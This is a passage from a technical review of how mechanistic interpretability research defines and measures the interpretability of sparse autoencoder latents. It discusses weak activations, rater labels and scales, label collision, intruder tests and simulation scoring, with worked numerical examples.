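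If this is the cause, correcting the direction should reduce the misfits in the weak intervals and leave the strong intervals almost unchanged. The misfits should also be clear cases of other concepts. There is some evidence for this explanation. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random starting point, and its autoencoder also had a latent for Arabic script. The activations of the two latents had a correlation of 0.91, but the second was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. A latent for Arabic script therefore doesn't have to be as unspecific at weak activations as the first one was. But the two language models also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the angle.

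#### Small effects on the model

Another defence is that weak activations may not matter much. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, so an activation of 0.5 has about a twentieth of the effect of an activation of 10. Bricken and colleagues think large activations generally have larger effects in deeper models too, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for this.

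The small effects of individual weak activations can add up. The weakest interval of the invented sea latent holds a quarter of its total activation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured impact by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how the accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 10% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 31% of its impact, and the half that activated it least accounted for about 23%. These were ordinary neurons, though, and latents are inactive on most inputs, so their impact may be more concentrated.

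To support this defence, researchers would have to remove only a latent's weak activations and show that the model's predictions hardly change. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports, without giving figures, that removing small activations does some damage, though less than removing large ones. The commenter argues that later parts of the network may use the weak activations. If a later latent combines weak activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent with a little positive sentiment, a researcher who understands the bridge latent only at full strength can't explain the later latent.

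Quirke and colleagues removed the distinction between weak and strong activations by training autoencoders and transcoders whose activations could only be 0 or 1. The reconstructions became less accurate, which suggests that differences in strength carry useful information. Some latents also fired very often, the most frequent on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary transcoder they compared fired on more than 10%. These very frequent latents tended to be hard to interpret.

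On a language model with 135 million parameters, the binary transcoders matched or beat the ordinary ones when every latent counted equally, but often did worse when latents counted in proportion to how often they fired. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations had moved into the frequent latents, and that researchers may never be able to remove polysemanticity completely, but they say they can't prove this.

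Their own results on a larger model (1.7 billion parameters) are more favourable. On a test of whether a label identifies the tokens that activate a latent, the binary transcoder scored higher even after weighting by frequency, at 0.80 against 0.66. This was a single training run. The method also removes differences among strong activations, so the loss of accuracy doesn't measure how much the weak ones contribute.

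#### Concepts that come in degrees

A latent's meaning may also be supposed to change with the strength of its activation. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, scaling a feature's direction up or down represents the same feature at different intensities. A latent for anger that fires weakly on "irritated" and strongly on "furious" would then be working properly, although a rater might find the weak examples less convincing. The Golden Gate Bridge latent could be similar if its activation tracks how closely a landmark resembles the bridge, but that wouldn't explain activations on irrelevant text.

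This explanation is easy to invent after seeing the examples. Even the sea latent's activations could be said to measure "how literally nautical" a word is. To support such an explanation, someone should state the scale in advance and then show that new examples fall in the right order along it. If the explanation is right, accuracy in the test with intruders from other deciles should also rise with the distance between deciles and be the same in both directions. Paulo and Belrose found no clear evidence of either pattern.

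A model may also split a graded concept between several latents. *Limitations on the Interpretability of Learned Features* works through the case of a day's temperature in a one-layer model. Suppose a latent adds 2 to the logit of "hot" and 1 to the logit of "mild" for each unit of activation, and has enough influence to determine the prediction. The ratio of their probabilities is then

$$\frac{P(\text{hot})}{P(\text{mild})} = e^{(2-1)a} = e^{a}$$

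where $a$ is the latent's activation. The ratio is about 2.7 at an activation of 1 and 7.4 at an activation of 2, and it can only keep rising. If the ratio between two words rises and then falls as a concept gets stronger, one latent can't reproduce it, and the model needs two or more that fire together. A rater who examined one of them alone would see only part of the concept, and might call it uninterpretable even though the autoencoder had recovered it correctly. This is a theoretical argument, and it doesn't tell us how often real latents behave this way.

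*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) sets a stricter standard for understanding a latent. One must know that it fires if and only if a concept is present, and also either explain why it fires as strongly as it does or claim that the strength has no significance. The researchers tested whether the units in their models could work as simple on-off switches, and some didn't seem able to. One unit in a circuit that counts brackets takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of other units grow steadily as the text goes on, which helps the model pay more attention to recent tokens. The researchers consider these units understandable, although no single description of the text would fit the bracket unit at all three values.

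## Interpretable as describable in a short label

Some studies ask raters to write a short label for a latent, and treat the latent as interpretable if the raters can do so. They do this because researchers usually want to tell someone what a latent stands for or decide what to do about it, and both are hard without words.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that shows how labels can be useful. It was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data, so it learned mostly gender. A person looked through the latents with the most influence on the classifier and switched off those unrelated to profession, such as one that fires on female-related words in biographies of women. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The researchers found this hard to try with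 neurons because they couldn't tell what the neurons responded to.

Writing a label also commits the rater to a claim that anyone can check against other text, such as "words about the sea". A rater who reports only a feeling that 20 snippets belong together can hardly be wrong about that feeling.

### Yes, maybe or no

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters for labels when they compared a standard sparse autoencoder with their gated design, which determines whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Raters had to decide whether there was an explanation of the latent's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples". They typed in the explanation if they had one, and chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" for whether the latent was interpretable. With this wording, a rater can answer "yes" even if the latent's weak activations make no sense.

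Five raters judged 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. The researchers scored a no as 0, a maybe as 1 and a yes as 2. They paired each gated latent with a standard one from the same part of the same model, judged by the same rater. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (p = 0.060), so the researchers concluded only that they were at least comparable to the standard ones. That difference totals about 22 points over 171 pairs, which could mean that the gated latent scored one point higher in 22 pairs, or that it got a yes and the standard one a no in 11.

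Nearly all of the difference came from autoencoders trained on MLP layer outputs, where it was 0.40 (p = 0.003). The difference was 0.05 and −0.07 at the other two sites.

Different sets of ratings can have the same average on this scale. If raters answer yes for 50 of 100 latents and no for the rest, the average is 1. The average is also 1 if they answer maybe for all 100, and then the share of interpretable latents is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether a maybe counts as interpretable.

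It isn't clear what a "maybe" means here. The rater may have a label but doubt it, have one that fits only some of the examples, or see a theme but be unable to put it into words. The rater may also lack the background to recognize the theme, as a programmer might with a latent for a doctrine of contract law that a lawyer would find obvious.

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked follow-up questions of people who had chosen the midpoint of an opinion scale. The vast majority had no opinion and had picked the midpoint to avoid saying so. People rating latents probably have less reason to be embarrassed, since "no" is an acceptable answer. But if many of them answer "maybe" because they don't know, scoring that answer as 1 treats the rater's ignorance as a property of the latent. A follow-up question would be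 an easy way to check.

Several of the same researchers ran a larger study a few months later for *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced another type of autoencoder. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, for 405 judgments in all. They again answered yes, maybe or no and wrote a short explanation where they could. But this time they had to decide whether the latent was "mostly monosemantic", and they saw examples from the whole activation range. The three types of autoencoder got similar ratings. We can't compare these ratings with the earlier ones, because a latent that responds to both song lyrics and dates has an explanation but isn't monosemantic.

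### Ratings from 0 to 100

Marks and colleagues asked their raters for a written description and two ratings from 0 to 100, one for interpretability and one for semantic complexity. Separate ratings are sensible because a latent for the word "apple" could be perfectly clear but very simple, and a rater with only one scale might mark it down for being uninteresting.

The raters saw the tokens on which a unit fired most strongly, the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the unit off, and a series of shaded snippets. All the units came from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Some were random, and others were among the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a particular task. One task was the profession classifier. The other was subject–verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like **does**". The mean interpretability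 ratings were:

| Units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influential in verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influential in the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Latents scored higher than neurons throughout, and influential latents scored higher than random ones. The 81.5 figure may be partly due to the task, because many latents in the profession classifier detect gendered pronouns or names, which are among the easiest things in a language model to label. Latents that track grammatical number are harder to label.

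They are harder partly because raters tended to look for topics. Marks and colleagues noticed that people often wrote a label such as "text about politics" and overlooked syntax, such as the fact that every highlighted word was a plural noun. Take three invented snippets, with the firing tokens in bold:

- The **senators** blamed the minister
- New **taxes** angered the party
- Both **candidates** praised the mayor

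The label "politics" fits every bold word, but it also fits "minister", "party" and "mayor", on which the latent doesn't fire. A rater who ignores the unmarked words won't notice the mistake, and could write "politics" and still give the latent 90 out of 100, because raters judge interpretability based on their own reading. The figures in the table therefore measure how clear the units seemed to raters, and some of the units that seemed clearest may have been given the wrong label.

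Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine learning researchers from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme. A random sample of people would probably have disagreed more.

### Labels that many latents share

The same project released a set of labels written by experts who had seen each latent's full activation pattern. McCann (2026) analysed 722 of them in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. (The paper's counts for its two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, total 746 after removing one duplicate, and McCann doesn't explain the difference of 24.) The labels average 2.98 words, and only 235 of them are distinct. The paper reports that 82.1% of the latents share a label with at least one other latent, including 101 labelled "Plural nouns".

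McCann measures how far a label narrows down the choice of latent, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Singling out one latent among 722 takes log₂ 722 such answers, or about 9.5. If $n$ latents share a label, someone who has read it still needs log₂ $n$ more. That is zero for a unique label and about 6.7 for "plural nouns". Subtracting the average of this remainder from the total gives the information that the labels convey:

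$$I = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a \log_2 n_a$$

$N$ is the number of latents and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$. Suppose there are eight latents. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have "she", and the other two each have a unique label. The total is 3 bits and the remainder is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 1.25 bits, so the labels convey 1.75 bits.

For the real labels, the remainder is 2.85 bits, so they convey about 6.65 of the 9.5 bits. A reader is left about as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely latents. The label "Plural nouns" accounts for about a third of the remainder.

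These numbers depend a lot on the sample. Nearly all of the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, the subjects of the circuits that Marks's team studied, and a random sample of latents would have more varied meanings. But a whole dictionary contains far more than 722 latents, so more of them could share the same short label. McCann expects different latents to share a label even more often when a machine writes the labels, but hasn't tested this.

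The calculation also counts labels as different whenever their wording differs. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, although a reader would learn the same thing from each. If we added a serial number to every label, the labels would convey the full 9.5 bits, but readers would learn nothing more about the latents.

### Whether a label has to identify the latent

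A label that fits 101 latents can be correct for every one of them. Whether such a shared label is good enough depends on what people use it for. Nobody needs a label to find a latent, because each latent already has an index number. The person repairing the profession classifier needed each label to be correct, but didn't need to distinguish one gender latent from another.

If a researcher reports that a model picks its verb using a "plural nouns" latent, readers may want to know which kind. According to the notes on latents with this label, one is active in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages. Of the 70 latents in the corpus with notes, 39 have a note containing a hedge such as "mostly" or "except", so the experts knew that the short label left something out.

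Some sharing of labels is harmless, because a model may well represent plural nouns at several layers, and the latents there are separate units even if they mean the same thing. But this can't explain all the sharing. The 101 latents labeled "plural nouns" come from 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of more than five per combination, and all ten latents labeled "she" come from a single combination.

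Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, distinguish monosemanticity from the requirement that each concept have only one unit. They call latents redundant if their directions are nearly identical. If the ten "she" latents are redundant in this sense, the autoencoder has learned one concept ten times, which is not a fault in the label. If they point in different directions, they contribute different things to the reconstruction, and "she" is probably too vague. McCann leaves separating harmless from harmful label sharing to later work.

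One of McCann's remedies is to test a label against a latent's closest neighbours. A judge who sees only the label has to distinguish text that activates this latent but not its neighbour from text that activates only the neighbour. If both latents respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" should score about 50%, which is chance. A remedy that takes less work is to divide a label's score by the number of latents that share it. This seems too harsh, because an accurate label would lose half its score whenever someone also used it for a latent in another layer.

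The preference for specific labels is older than this debate. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a procedure called MILAN that searches for a label $d$ with a high value of

$$\log_2 \frac{p(d \mid E)}{p(d)}$$

where $E$ is the set of image regions that activate a neuron. The numerator is the probability that a person would describe those regions this way, and the denominator is the probability of the same description for image regions in general. Say the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10 for "an animal", and 0.08 and 0.0025 for "a dog's ear". "An animal" is the likelier description of the neuron's images, but it scores only 1 bit and "a dog's ear" scores 5.

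Whether a broad or a specific label is better can depend on how the label is tested. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) compares the labels that do best on two tests. When the task is to pick out text on which a latent fires, the best labels tend to be broad categories, such as "code syntax and structure", because they cover more of the weaker cases. When the task is to write new text that makes the latent fire, the best labels tend to name something inside the category, such as assigning a variable in a particular programming language, because that leads directly to a strong case. A rater who can give only one short label has to choose between the two kinds.

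### Several labels for one unit

A rater could also write more than one label for a feature. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) automate this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. For each unit, PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by similarity and has a language model label each cluster. One GPT-2 XL neuron that an earlier study had marked as possibly monosemantic got labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. For another neuron, nearly all five labels included "units of time".

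PRISM always produces five labels, so the number of labels doesn't show how many meanings a unit has. Kopf and colleagues instead measure how similar the five labels are, and take high similarity as a sign of monosemanticity. They compared this measure with human judgment on only six units, all rated by one co-author, and report a high correlation.

To check the labels themselves, they generated text to fit each one and measured how well the unit's activation separated it from ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the results were:

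| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single labels from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* scored 0.64, while the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85. Part of that improvement comes from having five attempts, since even labels that belong to other neurons rise from 0.52 to 0.65 when only the best one counts. PRISM's best label still scores clearly higher than 0.65, but its average label scores no higher than OpenAI's.

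A latent's labels can also resemble each other and still describe it poorly. Among the models tested, latents from a Gemma model had the most similar labels at every layer, and so appeared the most monosemantic. Yet the best of their five labels scored only 0.54, and the average was 0.43. The labeling model may have defaulted to the same generic phrases for every cluster. PRISM also ranks long excerpts by mean activation, which probably doesn't suit latents that fire on only a few tokens.

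Someone who wants to know what a neuron responds to can count five labels as a success if they are all correct. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *SAGE*, where a language model tests and refines several explanations for each latent, partly because a single explanation can miss some of the patterns that activate it. But someone who wants to know what the model is representing when the neuron fires can't tell from the firing alone which of the five meanings is the reason. If the five are equally common, identifying the right one takes another log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

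The label has to be short because people can join any number of meanings with "or". Without a limit on length, every unit is describable, including the polysemantic neurons that sparse autoencoders are supposed to replace.

### Concepts without a name

A rater may also fail to write a label because the language has no word for the concept. OpenAI says short explanations are limited partly because a neuron may be highly polysemantic or may represent a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". The rater would answer no in both cases.

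Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for such concepts. They say a good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to be informative, and the same is true of a good label. As a proof of concept, they used a new word for length to control how long a language model's responses were. People already understand length, though, and learning a concept that only the model has would presumably be harder.

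If people learned such words, latents that raters now reject could become describable without any change in what activates them. Paulo and Belrose object to requiring a label, so they would not make a latent's interpretability depend on whether people have learned a word for it.

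## Interpretable as recognisable without a label

Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning "succinctly expressible in words". They cite one of their own earlier papers among those that make this assumption. Their 2025 preprint required intuitive understanding, but the version published in 2026 only requires that a person can tell text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. This criterion is easier to test, but a rater could meet it by relying on a cue that has little to do with the latent's meaning.

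They also have a practical reason, which is that when a study scores a latent through its label, the score depends on which examples the label's writer saw, how many there were, and whether the writer had to produce a short sentence or a longer explanation. A low score may result from any of these choices or from the latent itself.

### The intruder test

In the intruder test, the rater sees five 32-token snippets and has to pick the one on which the latent doesn't fire. The other four come from a single decile of the latent's activations. Paulo and Belrose take the intruder from a pool of text that activates other latents but not this one. They highlight random tokens in the intruder, matching the average number highlighted in the activating snippets, rounded down. A latent's score is the accuracy averaged over the deciles, and guessing gives 20%.

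Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves, on 56 latents from autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They answered 10 to 20 questions per latent on average. Their mean accuracy was 65%, but it varied widely between latents, with a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%. The later version covers 105 latents, with a mean accuracy of 64%.

A rater can reach an accuracy of about 65% in different ways. One is to recognise the intruder in 56% of questions and guess in the rest, since 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.2 is about 0.65. Alternatively, suppose the rater always knows the latent's theme, and 80% of the latent's firings fit it, the bar Elhage's team set for a neuron's strongest firings. All four activating snippets then fit the theme in only 41% of questions. In another 41%, one of them looks as out of place as the intruder, and in the rest two or more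 do. A rater who guesses among the snippets that don't fit will be right 67% of the time. A latent with an average score could therefore have a clear theme and some firings that don't fit it.

Scores for single latents are rough. A rater who guesses on all 15 questions will score above 30%, with five or more right, about one time in six. The raters also met each latent repeatedly and could remember what they had seen, while a language model answers each question with no memory of the others. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the latents to limit this, but memory may still partly explain why the raters mostly scored higher than Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the same latents.

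The preprint calls latents that score 20% or less "clearly uninterpretable". The later version calls them "probably uninterpretable just by looking at activating contexts", which allows that someone could understand some of them from their effect on the model's output.

### Forced choices between images

The idea comes from research on topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, showed people a topic's five most probable words and one word from another topic, and asked them which word didn't belong. Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple".

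A related task comes from image recognition research. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw reference images that activate a unit very strongly, usually beside others that activate it very little. They then chose which of two new images also activates the unit strongly. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

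Participants in the image task know which references activate the unit and have to extend the pattern to new images. In the intruder test, nobody tells the rater which snippets activate the latent, so the rater has to find the theme and the exception at the same time. The image task also contrasts a very high activation with a very low one, while the intruder test often contrasts a weak activation with none.

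Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the image task with 767 units from nine networks. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%. For two of the networks, they then made the choice slightly harder by taking the new images from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell nearly to chance with synthetic references. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one. If the same is true of latents, the difficulty of the intruder will affect which latents look interpretable as well as how many.

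### Errors that a missing label prevents

A bad label can't lower a latent's score in the intruder test. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model took the intruder test on latents from a protein model and separately wrote a one-sentence description of each latent. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and most descriptions named an amino acid and its surroundings. The researchers checked the descriptions of the 17 latents that passed. The amino acid was right every time, but the claim about the surroundings held up in only 11 of the 16 cases they could test. One description said a latent fired on certain amino acids at the end of a helix, but the latent fired no more often there than on the same amino acids elsewhere. If the researchers had scored latents by their descriptions, this one could have scored lower because of the describer's mistake.

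Labels can also make a latent seem more interpretable than it is. Zhang and Wang point out that a long label listing several unrelated triggers can score as well as the label of a latent with one meaning. The intruder test doesn't use labels, but it doesn't fully solve this problem.

If a latent fired equally often on song lyrics and on dates, the four activating snippets would split three to one in half of the questions. The odd snippet and the intruder would then both match no other snippet, and the rater would have to guess between them. In the other half, the four would split two and two or all be of one kind, so only the intruder would be unmatched. A rater who looked for the unmatched snippet would average 75%, well above the human mean. With five equally common meanings, the same strategy would give about 40%. The test therefore penalises latents with many meanings much more than latents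 with two.

A good latent can also fail because the test is faulty. The Boltz-1 researchers tried the test on 20 latents they knew responded to single amino acids. When they limited the judge to 16 tokens of output, it scored 17%, about the same as guessing. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%.

### Ways to find the intruder

A rater may pick the intruder by topic alone. Suppose a latent fires on plural nouns in political text, and a question contains four snippets about parliament and one about baking. The rater will correctly choose the baking snippet, but may not notice that every highlighted word in the others is a plural noun, and so may understand only half of what the latent responds to.

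Something similar happened with the protein latents. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found the intruder 36% of the time, slightly more often than the language model, at 34%. On the 150 questions where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other four examples, the language model's accuracy was 15%, no better than guessing. Its instructions told it to start from the amino acid, which probably made it rely more on that cue. No human took this test, and people might have paid more attention to the surroundings.

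The highlighting can also reveal which example is the intruder. The Boltz-1 researchers centred each activating example on the latent's peak activation. They calculated that if they had highlighted random positions in the intruder, a program given only the positions of the marks could have found it 80% of the time. They instead copied the pattern of marks from another of the latent's own examples, and the program's accuracy fell to 20%. Paulo and Belrose highlight random tokens in the intruder. Their highlighting could reveal much less, depending on how they cut their snippets, but a rater might still notice highlights on words like "of" that no latent with a clear theme would activate on.

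Another gap in the test is that a rater can pass a latent without knowing where it doesn't fire. Of two protein latents that passed, one fires on 98% of all tryptophans, and the other fires on only 0.3% of all histidines, those in a particular site of certain enzymes. "Responds to tryptophan" describes the first latent almost completely. "Responds to histidine" would be enough for the second to pass, but it would be wrong about almost every histidine.

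Researchers could make the test harder by choosing intruders that resemble the activating examples. For the invented sea latent, a snippet about children swimming in a lake would show whether the rater thinks the latent is about the sea or about water in general. The software library that contains Paulo and Belrose's test can already select non-activating text similar in meaning to the activating text, an option described in *Automated Interpretability*.

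No level of difficulty is obviously right, though. Chang's team suspected that one of their topic models scored badly partly because its topics were correlated, so the intruder could come from a topic close to the one shown. A low score against a close intruder may mean that the theme is vague, or only that the intruder was very similar to it. It would help if studies reported accuracy for both random and similar intruders.

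### Replacing the rater with a formula

Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster measure that needs neither a label nor a rater. It uses the same lists of numbers, called embeddings, with which they compared snippets from different deciles. For a new snippet $q$ that activates the latent, they compute

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

Here $e_i^+$ are the embeddings of $N$ other activating snippets from the same decile, $e_i^-$ are those of $N$ snippets that don't activate the latent, and the cosine measures similarity. A positive value means the new snippet is closer to the activating ones. They do the reverse for a new snippet that doesn't activate the latent. The latent's score reflects how well the measure separates the two kinds of snippet.

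In the preprint, these scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test, compared with 0.84 for a language model's accuracy on the same test. Paulo and Belrose attribute the weaker correlation to the embedding model, which was small, probably didn't process the highlighting properly, and responded to the whole snippet more than to the active token. For example, the activating snippets of a latent that fires on plural nouns in any kind of text have no topic in common, so their average similarity to each other might be 0.15, the same as to other text. $\Delta_+$ would then be zero, even though a person looking at the highlighted words would soon see the pattern.

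The later version supports this diagnosis. The correlation rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained a larger embedding model on highlighted examples. But they chose the roughly 300 latents for this training by requiring high scores on two tests that use labels. The improved measure can score a latent without a label, but its standard for interpretability comes from latents that labels describe well.

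### Whether interpretability needs words

A rater who passes the intruder test but can't name the theme has what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tacit knowledge as the intuitive understanding that guides an expert's judgment and is hard to put into words.

People who want labels can reply that recognising a feature without a label does little to explain a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations that are, among other things, falsifiable. They hold that we understand something when we can compress our observations of it and use the compressed version to reproduce them or predict new ones. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), anyone who wants to verify a model's decisions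 or debug its failures needs at least a way to communicate with it, ideally a formal language with a fixed vocabulary.

If raters can recognise a feature but can't put it into words, it is hard to check what they are recognising. Two raters may both score 90%, one by following the topic and the other by following the grammar, and their answers might never show the difference. Recognition that can't be put into words also can't be used in an explanation such as "the model chose a plural verb because a latent for plural nouns fired".

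A meaning can be passed on without words, however. The participants in the image experiments learned what activates a unit from examples alone, and people with no experience of such networks did about as well as experts. Even a single photograph gave 73% accuracy. Their understanding was also falsifiable in one sense, because each new pair of images could prove them wrong. This is enough for some purposes. In the experiment by Marks's team, the person who repaired the profession classifier had to decide whether each latent was relevant to the task, and could have done that from the snippets without writing anything down.

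A natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal state into English text, and a second network tries to reconstruct the state from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the text can identify a state well enough to reconstruct it without saying anything about what the state does.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists a coherent set of inputs and a short description as separate criteria, and argues that some criteria in use concern whether people can understand a unit rather than whether it has one meaning. Requiring a description seems to be one of these. The requirement is reasonable for someone who has to write an explanation, but failing to meet it is a poor reason to conclude that a latent has no single meaning.

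How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how many latents people can recognise but not describe. Paulo and Belrose take their results to support the view that raters don't need explicit interpretations. But their raters only had to pick out the intruder, and may well have thought "units of measurement" before choosing. All 17 protein latents that passed also got a description with the right amino acid, so at that level people could describe every latent they could recognise. This is weak evidence, because the judge favoured latents with a consistent amino acid, which are the easiest to name. Researchers could count the disputed latents directly by asking people for a label after they correctly identify the intruder.

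## Interpretable as predictable from the label

A label can fit every snippet its writer saw and still be wrong about most other text. Researchers who equate interpretability with predictability therefore treat a label as a claim about text that nobody has inspected yet, and test it on such text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses the strictest form of the claim, that a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to a given concept. Few labels would meet that standard, so most studies measure how well a person or language model can predict activations from the label alone.

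In such a test it doesn't matter how convincing the label sounds. "Various nouns" may be true of every token on which a latent fires, but it gets a low score because it also fits countless tokens on which the latent is silent. Zhang and Wang write the benefit of a label as the difference between two average scores:

$$\text{lift}=\mathbb{E}\big[s(p_{\text{label}},y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[s(p_0,y)\big]$$

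Here $y$ is what the latent does on a new text, $p_{\text{label}}$ is a prediction based on the label, $p_0$ is an uninformed prediction, and $s$ scores each prediction against $y$. If label-based predictions of whether the latent fires are right for 85% of texts, and coin tosses would be right for 50%, the lift is 35 percentage points. Studies differ mainly in their choice of $y$, which may be how strongly the latent fires, whether and where it fires, or which of several texts makes it fire most.

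### How strongly the latent fires

OpenAI introduced a test called simulation in 2023, for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron after reading the five 64-token excerpts that activated it most, with activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Then GPT-4, given only the label, assigned a number from 0 to 10 to each token of new excerpts. The neuron's score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $p_t$:

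$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Suppose two predictors have the label "words about the sea" for the invented sea latent and see a text of five tokens:

| | The | tide | reached | our | harbour | Correlation |
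|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | |
| First predictor | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Second predictor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.36 |

The first predictor reverses the relative strengths of the two sea words and still scores 0.90, while the second misses one of the words and scores 0.36. Finding the tokens on which the latent fires therefore matters much more than getting the strengths right. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) say this is true of simulation for latents in general, because latents are zero on nearly every token. The correlation also ignores scale, so a predictor who halved every number would get the same score.

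Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on text unlike the test text, since they only describe a correlation. Testing a label on new text from the same source is a fairly easy test. A label such as "questions about the meaning of songs" might predict the activity of BERT's neuron 221 well on new questions from Quora but fail completely on Wikipedia.

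Bricken and colleagues adapted simulation to latents by having Claude predict activations for 60 examples of nine tokens each, for a total of 540 predictions per latent. Six examples came from the top of the activation range, 24 came from lower intervals, ten came from random text, and 20 showed the latent's top tokens in different contexts. For a latent that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, those 20 would include "the" in other kinds of writing, so a predictor with the label "the word 'the'" would make many mistakes. The score was a Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the activations instead of their values. Claude predicted latents significantly better than neurons.

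This mixture contains far more firings than ordinary text does. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for that by weighting each example by how often its kind occurs, but this put nearly all the weight on random text, where the latents almost never fire. A predictor could then score well by answering zero nearly everywhere, and even a low rate of false alarms reduced its score sharply. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, a predictor who wrongly expects it on 1% of the other tokens raises about 100 false alarms for every real firing. Many latents' scores dropped close to zero under this weighting, while the scores of neurons, which fire more often, dropped less. The unweighted scores are more informative about the label, but they overstate how well it would work on ordinary text.

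Testing for predictability also favours simple latents. When Bricken and colleagues ran the test on the language model with shuffled weights, its latents had a higher median score than those of the real model, because many of them respond to a single token and are easy to predict. Among latents that respond to more than one token, those from the real model scored higher.

#### Which tokens the latent promotes

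Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the same labels could predict each latent's effect on the output. For each latent, they gave Claude 100 tokens and asked which could plausibly come next after the latent fired. Half were random, and half ranked between 10th and 60th by logit weight. They left out the top ten because Claude had seen them when it wrote the label. Given the label "words about the sea", a predictor should accept "shore" and reject "invoice", but "floor" might be harder to judge, because the latent promotes it as part of "ocean floor".

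Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. For the shuffled model, the results centred on chance, as expected, although someone who relied only on the activation test would have preferred that model's latents.

### Whether and where it fires

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier of whether text activates the latent. Someone who knew only where a latent fires, and guessed its average strength there, would capture most of the variation in its activations.

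They propose four such tests, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, the predictor reads the label and five short texts, and says whether the latent fires anywhere in each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the predictor says whether all of them fit the label. In some of the texts, the wrong tokens are marked.

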